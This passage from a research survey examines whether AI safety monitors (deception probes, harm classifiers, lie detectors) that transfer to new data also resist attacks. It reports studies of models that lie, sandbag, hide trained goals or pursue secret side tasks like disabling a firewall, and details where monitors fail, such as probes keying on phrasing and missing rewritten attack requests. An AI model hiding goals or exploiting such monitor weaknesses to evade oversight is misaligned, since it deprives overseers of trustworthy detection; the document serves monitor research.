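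However, those gains are relative to a low prediction, because adversarial training reduces accuracy on the standard test. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames of the first collection. The benefit was clearer on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

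Taori and colleagues also tested ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet, so better classifiers quickly narrowed the gap between the two.

The same happened with Swag, a set of language questions selected to defeat existing models. The best model scored 59 percent when Swag came out, and a new one scored 86 percent two months later. A new monitor may similarly do well on a fixed set of attacks collected against an old monitor, even if it can't withstand attacks designed against it.

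### Why natural shifts follow a line and attacks don't

Accuracy on familiar images often predicts accuracy on new ones almost perfectly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and plotted one accuracy against the other. When they converted the accuracies to standard deviations, the points often fell on a straight line. For 219 classifiers tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation. Changing a classifier's network design, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

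There were exceptions. In one test, classifiers judged whether a tissue image contained tumour. Among those with 95 percent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy on images from a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. *Models Out of Line* (2022) likewise found that no single measure, including accuracy on familiar data, predicted OOD accuracy across all its models and shifts. But the general pattern has held up. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on increasingly strong image changes, larger models did better on the changed images, and their higher accuracy on familiar images explained the improvement.

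Miller and colleagues exclude attacks from this pattern. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way have little or no resistance to attack, however accurate they are, but adversarial training and a few other methods can provide some. A classifier's accuracy on unattacked images therefore doesn't determine its accuracy under attack.

Their simplified mathematical model shows why the two cases differ. Take a linear classifier with weights w, scaled to length 1, and let z be its accuracy in standard deviations, so that z = 2 means 97.7 percent. A shift weakens the signal and also moves the data in some direction u, again of length 1. The new accuracy is

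z_new = a·z + b·(w · u)

where a and b describe the shift and are the same for every classifier. The first term is the straight line. The second is the departure from it, and its size depends on how closely u lines up with the classifier's weights.

As in the example of the 10,000 weak activations, a random direction u is almost perpendicular to w, and w · u is typically about 0.01 in size. Let a = 0.75 and b = 3. A classifier with z = 2 then drops to z_new = 1.5, plus or minus about 0.03, so its accuracy is about 93.3 percent, plus or minus 0.4 points. An adversary who knows w can choose u to point exactly opposite to w, so that w · u = −1. With a shift of the same size, z_new is then −1.5 and accuracy is 6.7 percent.

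The line therefore holds only when nobody has chosen the shift to target the classifier. If a monitor follows such a line on five new datasets, its developer has good reason to expect similar results on a sixth, but not against someone who is studying the monitor to evade it.

### When resisting attacks makes natural shifts worse

Adversarial training might seem likely to help with natural shifts too, by forcing a classifier to ignore features that an adversary can easily change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that it can do the reverse. They start with a linear model that predicts a number from two groups of features. Core features determine the answer, while spurious features merely go along with it in the training data. They prove that when an adversary can make changes of size ε, the model's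 average squared error is

adversarial loss = 0.36·s² + (0.80·s + ε‖θ‖)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary errors, and ‖θ‖ is the size of its weights θ, measured in a way that depends on the type of attack. The two constants are rounded. With no adversary, ε is 0 and the loss is s². As ε grows, training favors smaller weights more strongly, even if ordinary errors increase.

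Relying on spurious features can make a model more resistant to adversaries. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are always equal in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each, and its predictions on unaltered training data are the same either way. An adversary that can move the input a total distance of at most ε (an ℓ2 limit) can shift the first model's output by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favors the second model, which takes half of its prediction from a feature that may stop being predictive on new data.

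The result is different under an ℓ∞ limit, which applies to each feature separately. The adversary can then change both features by the full amount, so splitting the weight between them gives no protection. But if the spurious feature varies three times as much as the core one, a weight of one third on it affects the output as much as a weight of one on the core feature, and the adversary can shift the output by only ε/3. Training then favors the spurious feature.

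Moayeri and colleagues looked for this effect in 20 adversarially trained networks. One test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or random classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 percent of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the same class, and one trained against ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9 percent. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had a larger gap between the two kinds of background than ordinary networks did.

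Adversarial training did extra harm only when a shift broke the spurious link between objects and their backgrounds. On blurred and noisy images, which distort both the object and its background, adversarially trained networks did about as well as their lower standard accuracy would predict. They did worse than predicted on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

A spurious feature can improve resistance to attack. When Moayeri and colleagues tinted training images so that the color hinted at the class, a stronger link between color and class gave higher accuracy under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. Similarly, a monitor that scores well against a limited attack may be relying on a cue that is hard to change within the attack's limits, rather than tracking deception itself.

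Other comparisons support a trade-off, though not in every case. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet classifiers in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They found that, for a given network design, adversarial training improved resistance to attack but reduced accuracy on most out-of-distribution datasets. Training first on larger datasets improved accuracy under natural shifts.

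In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found conditions under which the trade-off reverses. In their analysis, training on data with ℓ∞ perturbations can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature if that feature is only moderately linked to the label, or if the link is strong but the core feature is easier to learn. They confirmed these results only for linear classifiers on artificial data, because it is hard to measure how easy a feature is to learn in real images.

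Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers also make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared two ResNet-50s, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, on 50,000 unaltered images. The adversarially trained one was less accurate overall, at 70.4 percent against 76.2, but correctly classified 2,140 images that the ordinary one got wrong. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on these images to fine patterns that mislead it, and removing fine detail corrected 32 percent of the errors. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary network had got all of these images wrong, so changing them could raise its score but not lower it.

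In their cropping test, trimming 2 percent from the edges removed about a third of the images from this group but added about as many others. Developers who repair a monitor one miss at a time can likewise create new misses, so they need to retest on all the data after each change.

### Whether resistance survives a change of data

A separate question is whether a classifier that resists attacks on familiar data also resists them on new data. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on images from several sources and tested them on an unseen source. In the PACS collection, for example, a classifier might be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then tested on sketches. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2 levels on a 255-level scale. The table gives the percentage of images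 from the unseen source that were classified correctly.

| Image collection | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (artistic styles) | 80.2 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 58.9 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 34.0 |
| VLCS (photographs from four datasets) | 74.6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 47.1 |
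| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 44.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital tissue images) | 93.6 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 61.0 |

In every row, attacks almost completely defeat the classifier that transfers better to the new source. If transfer were good evidence of robustness, that classifier should have resisted attacks better than the other.

The last column shows that resistance to attack often carries over to new data, though it weakens. On PACS, the adversarially trained classifier got 76.0 percent right under attack on familiar styles and 56.7 percent on the unseen one. On TerraIncognita, accuracy under attack fell from 52.9 percent at familiar camera locations to 4.0 percent at new ones. Lower accuracy without an attack explains only part of that drop, because accuracy under attack was about 74 percent of accuracy without one at familiar locations and only 14 percent at new locations.

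*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, also found that resistance to attacks partly carries over to new images. It tested 706 classifiers built to resist attacks, and those that resisted best on familiar images usually resisted best on new ones too. *RobustBench* (2020) had already reported this correlation, but Li and colleagues note that it used 39 models and three shifts. Even for the classifier that resisted best on familiar CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack fell from 70.7 percent on those images to an average of 44.4 percent on shifted ones.

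Resistance carried over less well to new kinds of attack. Li and colleagues found that resistance to small pixel changes poorly predicted resistance to attacks that recolor or warp the image. One classifier ranked 70th against the familiar attack on familiar images but third on average across new images and new attacks, because it did unusually well against the new attacks. A monitor that withstands one team's attack method may therefore fail against another method.

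### What carries over to monitors

The image results are a strong reason not to treat transfer as good evidence of robustness. They also cast some doubt on the idea that resisting adversaries requires transfer. The TerraIncognita classifier was right only 27.5 percent of the time at new locations, but it withstood attack on more than half of the images from familiar ones. That resistance would be useful only against an adversary limited to images from the familiar locations. Image tests usually impose this kind of limit, because the attacker must start from a given picture. A chatbot user can choose the topic, language and length of a message, and so can pick the kinds of input the monitor handles worst.

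Small pixel changes have no exact counterpart in language. Changing each pixel by 2 levels out of 255 can't turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, so testers know that the correct label is still "dog". With text, adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while replacing every word can leave it intact. Testers must therefore check that each rewritten request is still harmful, and a limit on the number of changed words poorly describes what an attacker can do. The recoloring and warping attacks, which don't keep each pixel close to its original value, are probably a better guide to attacks on text. Taori and colleagues mention one parallel in text, an earlier study by Belinkov and Bisk, which found that robustness to artificial one-word substitutions carried over only to a limited extent to natural ones.

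The near-zero scores in the table also understate how well many deployed monitors would resist attack. Those attacks used full knowledge of the classifier to compute the most damaging pixel changes, whereas a user may learn only whether the model answered. Activations are continuous numbers, as pixels are, so a probe may be just as vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes in its input. But a user can change the activations only by changing the text, which may not allow the most damaging changes.

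The image results may be too optimistic for a model whose training rewards low monitor scores. In an image test, the attacker can make only small changes to a given photograph. Training can change a model's activations over thousands of steps, with no natural equivalent of the image test's 2-level limit. An image classifier's resistance to small changes is therefore weak evidence about a probe whose inputs can change this much.

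Taori and colleagues could detect weak correlations because they tested so many classifiers. With only ten monitors, a measured correlation of 0.5 between transfer and resistance to attack would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86.

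## How well deception and harm monitors transfer to new datasets and models

Monitors' accuracy on new data is much harder to predict than image classifiers' accuracy. Some monitors that scored nearly perfectly on data like their training data did no better than guessing on a new dataset, while others kept almost all their accuracy. Much of the difference comes from what each monitor learned to detect.

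### An early success and a correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on short statements of fact, each following an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. They then tested it on longer scenarios, such as a model concealing an insider trade or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. This was early evidence that a probe can learn something about deception in general from one narrow kind of lie.

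The share of lies caught at a fixed threshold is less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across many harmless replies. When they set the threshold using the averages instead, the share of lies caught in a roleplaying test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The mistake doesn't affect AUROC, but a developer who trusted the original figure would have underestimated how many lies the probe misses.

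### Harm probes that learned the phrasing

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse failure in probes for harmful requests. The researchers trained each probe on one public dataset of harmful requests and on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions. On held-out examples from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98 percent for every model.

They then tested the probes on three datasets not used to train them. Dolly contains ordinary instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of each dataset that the probes flagged when their harmful training examples came from a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions. A perfect probe would score 0 on Dolly and 100 on the other two.

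| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.4 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Six of the seven probes flagged a larger share of the harmless instructions than of the HarmBench requests. Reversing their outputs would have worked better at this threshold, but an operator would have needed labelled examples of the new data to know that. Probes trained on a different harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did somewhat better, flagging 10 to 31 percent of HarmBench, 12 to 43 percent of AdvBench, and 12 to 21 percent of the harmless Dolly instructions.

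Wang and colleagues ran three more tests to find out what the probes had learned. First, they trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the familiar datasets was between 84 and 100 percent, and usually above 95. A probe could therefore score well on those datasets by recognizing vocabulary, without detecting harm.

Next, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes flagged 63 to 92 percent of these innocent requests. After GPT-4o reworded the innocent requests from two of the datasets, the probes flagged only 0 to 17 percent of them. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the phrasing.

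The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of prompts that contain alarming words but are safe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

These tests show what information the probes used, but not what the activations contained. In the training data, harmful requests shared a style that the harmless ones lacked, so a probe could score almost perfectly by learning the style.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

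Deception is harder to detect because a lie can take almost any form. Researchers often train lie detectors on lies written by people or other models, known as off-policy data. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether this explained earlier failures by collecting on-policy lies, which come from the monitored models themselves. They asked a model a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for second answers that contradicted the first. This gave them about 200,000 labelled answers from eight model families in 12 settings.

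Training on on-policy data did not make lie detection transfer well to new kinds of lie. Models from Google's Gemma-3 family were fine-tuned to judge whether an answer was a lie, using half of the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training. On the other kinds, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new kinds of lie.

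One of the few detectors that transferred was trained on models denying they could handle ASCII art. It also detected models deliberately playing chess badly, perhaps because both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect deception in roleplay.

Some of the test cases may not contain a lie. In one setting, a star marked the correct answer in earlier examples. The model then chose a wrong answer because it had a star, and gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that produces the justification may have no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, the model isn't concealing anything that a detector could uncover by asking it whether it lied.

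Large models did well without special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked about the lies. General models may cope better with new lies because they have no narrow set of training lies to overfit. They can still fail when the transcript contains too little evidence. Cooney and colleagues gave a strong language model transcripts that included any written reasoning but not the instructions to lie. It judged most recent reasoning models very accurately, but did little better than guessing on Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning.

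### Lies that come from training

In the tests so far, a prompt usually caused the model to lie. Developers worry more about a model whose training has given it something to hide. According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark Liars' Bench (2025) covers both cases, and two established kinds of lie detector scored near chance in many of its settings.

Cooney and colleagues suspected that some of the models in earlier tests weren't lying, because training can teach a model to give a false answer without the model believing that the answer is false. They trained 13 new models with hidden behaviors, including one that treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They checked these models' beliefs more carefully and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

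They then compared several detectors on these models and on ordinary models that a prompt had told to lie:

- The probe design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reads the activations behind the answer.
- Their own "Did-You-Lie" probe first asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations behind its yes or no.
- The "unrelated questions" detector asks 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

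| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector that passes 99 percent of honest answers and catches 5 percent of lies scores 0.52.

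The team trained a fresh set of detectors for each model, so the results can't be explained by activations moving away from an old probe. To separate the other possible causes, they prompted an ordinary model to behave like the one trained to hide its beliefs about gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did no better than chance on the prompted model, so it had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training caused its weaker result on the trained models.

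A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had chosen lies that were visible in the reasoning.

### Whether the activations hold a better signal

A probe can fail on new data because the model's activations no longer distinguish good cases from bad, or because they still do but the probe uses the wrong part of the activations. Training the probe better can fix only the second problem.

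*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Deception probes on Gemma 3 models scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on examples in varied styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen. The information needed to detect deception was already in the models, but the original training data varied too little in style for the probes to separate deception from style.

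This repair covers only changes of style. Kumar also found that probes failed to transfer between subject areas because of how the activations represent deception, rather than because of a poor choice of layer. Any single direction in the activations gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more directions did much better. To check whether the probes were merely measuring the model's uncertainty about the next word, Kumar removed the effect of that uncertainty, which changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

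*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a way to choose better directions for a deception probe. The method splits a model's activations into principal components, the main directions along which they vary. For each component, a language model reads the examples with the highest and lowest values and judges whether the two groups differ in a way that suggests deception in general. The method then trains the probe on only the most promising components.

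On a test about insider trading, the new probe closed 78 percent of the performance gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data itself. On a sandbagging test, it closed only 25 percent. The directions that the ordinary probe relied on most appeared to encode surface features of its training data.

Another approach is to build separate probes for different kinds of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the instructions given to the model while collecting training examples explain 70 percent of a probe's performance. Targeting particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, improved accuracy by 20 percent on average across ten scenarios. An earlier version, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), recommends that organizations build probes for the specific threats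 they face.

That advice works only if an organization can foresee the threat. The benefit of the team's more varied training data also hasn't carried over reliably. When Cooney and colleagues used that data to retrain the Goldowsky-Dill probe on many models, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

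### A much larger training set

The best evidence that one probe can detect many kinds of deception comes from FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues' collection of 163,016 transcripts. They narrowed the problem to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The transcripts in the training data show the truth, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed.

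Most of the 28 families of transcripts in FIBS end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no. Both the earlier answer and this final reply can be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. A probe can't succeed just by detecting a lie in the conversation, because the reply that follows a lie may be an honest confession. FIBS also balances honest and deceptive examples and controls for length, to remove other shortcuts.

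They tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal job and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well, such as disabling a firewall. After each action, they did the following:

1. They added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?"
2. They filled in the answer "No" and recorded the probe's score.
3. They replaced the answer with "Yes" and recorded the score again.
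4. They used the difference between the two scores as the measure of suspicion.

If the agent is working on its secret task, "No" is a lie and "Yes" is a confession, so the difference should be large.

Probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of office-like scenarios, and 0.980 on BashArena, a set of system administration jobs. The best text monitors given only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a 1 percent false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged from the start of the secret task onwards was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

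Those detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team set each threshold using the test data. The comparison with text monitors was also uneven, because the text monitors didn't see the agents' reasoning or the system prompt containing the secret instructions, and commercial models' safety filters blocked many of the requests to judge suspicious steps.

Two other tests used thresholds set in advance to flag 5 percent of honest FIBS examples. In the first, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe, which was the most flexible, caught 86 to 100 percent of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4 percent of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, it caught every deceptive answer and flagged no honest ones, while linear probes caught only 17 percent of the deceptive answers.

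In the second test, a hint led models to abandon an answer they had given ten times out of ten without it. The probe had to detect whether they were lying when they said the hint made no difference. On most of the larger models, the axial probe caught 53 to 97 percent of the lies and flagged 0 to 7 percent of honest replies. This test resembles the star test from Hopkins and colleagues, but it has better evidence that the models knew what had influenced them. The models the researchers checked mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 98 to 100 percent of the deceptive cases.

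The added question probably explains part of this success. The probe reads only the last exchange, which looks much like its training data even when the rest of the transcript doesn't. This removes some of the format differences that made other monitors fail, but not all of them, because the activations in that exchange still depend on everything before it. On BashArena, asking specifically about a "hidden side task" raised AUROC by up to 0.12, and the main results there use that question.

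### What the extra data, design and model size contributed

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the amount of training data affected transfer more than the number of families of deception it covered. They trained 640 probes on one model, varying the number of families while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Using more families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 examples and by at most 0.005 with 39,000. Going from 39,000 examples to the full training set of about 153,000 improved every probe they tested, although usually by 0.01 or less.

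This needn't conflict with Kumar's result. Varied styles helped there because style was what changed in the test. Many FIBS families have different topics but share the same ending, so adding another may not remove any shortcut that the others left. Transfer seems to depend on whether the training data breaks the particular correlation that will fail later, which can't be judged from the number of datasets.

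Probe design had a less consistent effect. A large advantage on familiar data didn't reliably stay large on new data. On held-out FIBS examples, the axial probe scored 0.998 and linear probes averaged 0.925, but on SHADE-Arena the designs scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial probe scored 0.98 and the linear probe scored 0.89.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the hidden-behavior models from Cooney and colleagues. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, which was trained on lies about which country a city is in. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, a bit less than half of the improvement came from the axial probe's more flexible design. The rest came from the training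 data and other differences between the two studies, whose effects the researchers haven't separated.

Both teams found that detection works better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all their detectors did better on prompted lies as the models' general ability rose. The rank correlations between ability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

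In the FIBS tests, monitoring was unreliable on the smallest models in ways that a single AUROC would not show. On Qwen3.5-2B, rewording the added question changed a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33. On Nemotron-3 Nano, leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript lowered AUROC to between 0.47 and 0.60, around chance. On the largest Nemotron model, doing so changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

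A detector that asks the model about itself also depends on how well the model can answer. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four hidden behaviors on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions about them, while two newer Qwen models did so on 0 to 2.5 percent. This may be one reason results from older models don't carry over to newer ones.

Both teams trained new probes for each model, so their findings show how well the training recipes transfer across models, not whether an existing probe still works after the model changes.

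### Detecting the lie, or something that goes with it

A transfer test can't expose a shortcut that works in every dataset, such as answer length in the earlier example. A more informative test changes only the property of interest, or keeps that property fixed and changes everything else. Wang and colleagues did the first when they removed the harm from a request but kept its phrasing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a similar test for lying. They trained a model to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer, and to behave normally for users on the free tier. The model tells both groups that it has no hidden goal, which is a lie only when the user is a business customer. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of honest answers, the axial probe flagged 94 percent of the denials to business customers and 2 percent of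 those to free users.

The probe can't have relied only on the wording of the denial. It also can't have reacted only to the mention of a business customer, because it gave low scores when the model truthfully told such customers that it had no other goal. This is much better evidence that the probe tracks what the model believes than another high score on a new dataset would be.

The result also shows that a probe for knowing falsehoods can't detect a goal that the model doesn't recognize as its own at that moment. If a model behaves badly only under certain conditions, a test under other conditions may find nothing. For example, one of the hidden-behavior models deliberately answers mathematics questions wrongly. The probe scored only 0.63 on the model's denials of this behavior, but 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of it.

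Other results are consistent with a probe detecting only a correlate of deception. On the eight hidden-goal models, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while a baseline without a probe had a median of 0.913. For the baseline, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting that it hadn't. The probe may therefore be measuring something close to the model's tendency to confess. If so, training might suppress that tendency and leave the hidden goal intact.

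The probe missed many lies even when it transferred well. With thresholds that allowed at most 2 percent false alarms, it caught between 5 and 94 percent of the lies told by these eight models, with a median of 40 percent.

None of the FIBS tests had an adversary trying to evade the probe. The agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena had secret tasks, and the hidden-goal models had learned to deceive the people questioning them, but nobody rewarded any of them for lowering the probe's score. No monitor was running while the BashArena agents worked, so they had no feedback to learn from. The results therefore show that the probes can detect models that hide things from people, but they don't show whether the probes can detect models that are trying to evade them.

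Cooney and colleagues didn't test their detectors against adversaries either. They say an important next step is to train deceptive models directly against the detectors.

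## Monitors scored on both natural shifts and attacks

To see whether the monitors that transfer best also resist attacks best, we need many monitors that have each taken both kinds of test. For misuse monitors, the best comparison covers 16 classifiers that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. It comes from the January 2026 study in which Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the Gemini probes described earlier. Benchmarks for detecting machine-written text offer a second comparison, on a different task but with better-matched false alarm rates.

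### Sixteen classifiers for cyberattack requests

Thirteen of the classifiers are probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other three are Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash Lite and Pro used as text monitors, all with the same instructions for spotting cyberattack requests.

The probes trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The researchers then counted how many attacks each classifier missed in five test sets:

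- Short attacks, which are the closest to the training data.
- Long-context attacks, where the request sits among up to a million tokens of computer code. Only one of the probes trained on prompts this long.
- Multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start out harmless and turn malicious. The training data included 41 of them.
- Published jailbreaks applied to the short attacks. The training data had none.
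- A red-teaming set of 431 prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised short attack requests by rewriting them. The training data had none of these either.

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold using short prompts only. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, so lowering the threshold to catch another 10 percent of attacks was worthwhile only if it added less than 1 percentage point of false alarms. They set no threshold for the text monitors, because these answer only yes or no.

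The table shows the ten classifiers with the lowest overall error, all below 4 percent on the study's weighted measure. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. A rolling probe does this within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by automated trial and error, designed two of the probes. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of attacks missed, and the last gives the percentage of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity that the classifier flagged.

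| Classifier | Long-context | Multi-turn | Published jailbreaks | Red-teaming | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 19.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 20.85 | 10.64 | 33.87 | 13.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41 | 27.41 | 10.64 | 41.76 | 14.75 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 29.34 | 3.33 | 35.50 | 4.92 |
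| Rolling probe (selected) | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 11.48 |
| Rolling probe, larger | 5.19 | 32.05 | 3.62 | 50.58 | 6.56 |
| Rolling probe, scored by its highest tokens | 1.73 | 22.01 | 3.58 | 22.97 | 11.48 |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.76 | 32.05 | 11.28 | 27.61 | 6.56 |
| AlphaEvolve probe, early version | 7.79 | 33.20 | 42.28 | 28.07 | 1.64 |

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work missed 3.03 percent of long-context attacks and 2.41 percent of published jailbreaks, but 42.46 percent of the red-teaming set. A developer who saw only the two low figures would badly underestimate how often rewritten requests get past the probe.

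The simple averaging probe is a useful comparison because its false alarm rates were broadly similar to the selected probe's. It missed nearly all the long-context attacks, 70.48 percent of published jailbreaks, and 63.32 percent of multi-turn attacks. The selected probe's better design cut misses by more than half on all three of these transfer tests, but only from 47.56 to 42.46 percent on the rewritten requests from red-teaming.

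More varied training data helped somewhat more. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its miss rate from 87.88 to 1.34 percent in long contexts and from 43.39 to 35.50 percent in red-teaming. Its false-alarm rate on harmless long prompts rose from zero to 1.17 percent, so part of that gain may come from flagging more prompts overall.

### Do the rankings agree?

Kramár and colleagues don't report how the columns correlate, but anyone can work it out from their table. Rank the ten classifiers from fewest to most misses in two columns, and let d be the difference between a classifier's two ranks. For n classifiers, the Spearman rank correlation is

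correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

A value of −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. For example, the selected probe ranks fourth on multi-turn attacks and eighth on the red-teaming set, so its d² is 16. The d² values for all ten classifiers sum to 82.5, so the correlation is 1 − 495/990 = 0.50.

The next table gives the correlation of each column with the red-teaming column, adjusted slightly for ties.

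| Attacks missed | Ten best classifiers | All 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.53 | +0.57 |
| Multi-turn | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Long-context | +0.25 | +0.41 |
| Published jailbreaks | −0.47 | +0.22 |

With ten classifiers, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. None of the correlations across these ten is that large.

Even if the +0.50 for multi-turn attacks is real, it's hard to attribute to transfer, because short attacks involve much less of a shift and give a similar +0.53. The multi-turn set is also a doubtful example of a natural shift, since it simulates people who reveal their intent gradually to get past a monitor.

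The negative figure for published jailbreaks is surprising, since those are attacks too. The attention probe missed only 2.40 percent of the published jailbreaks but 43.39 percent of the red-teaming set, while the early AlphaEvolve probe missed 42.28 percent of the jailbreaks and 28.07 percent of the red-teaming set. Here, a good score on a fixed set of older attacks did not predict good performance on new ones, even though the new ones were fairly simple.

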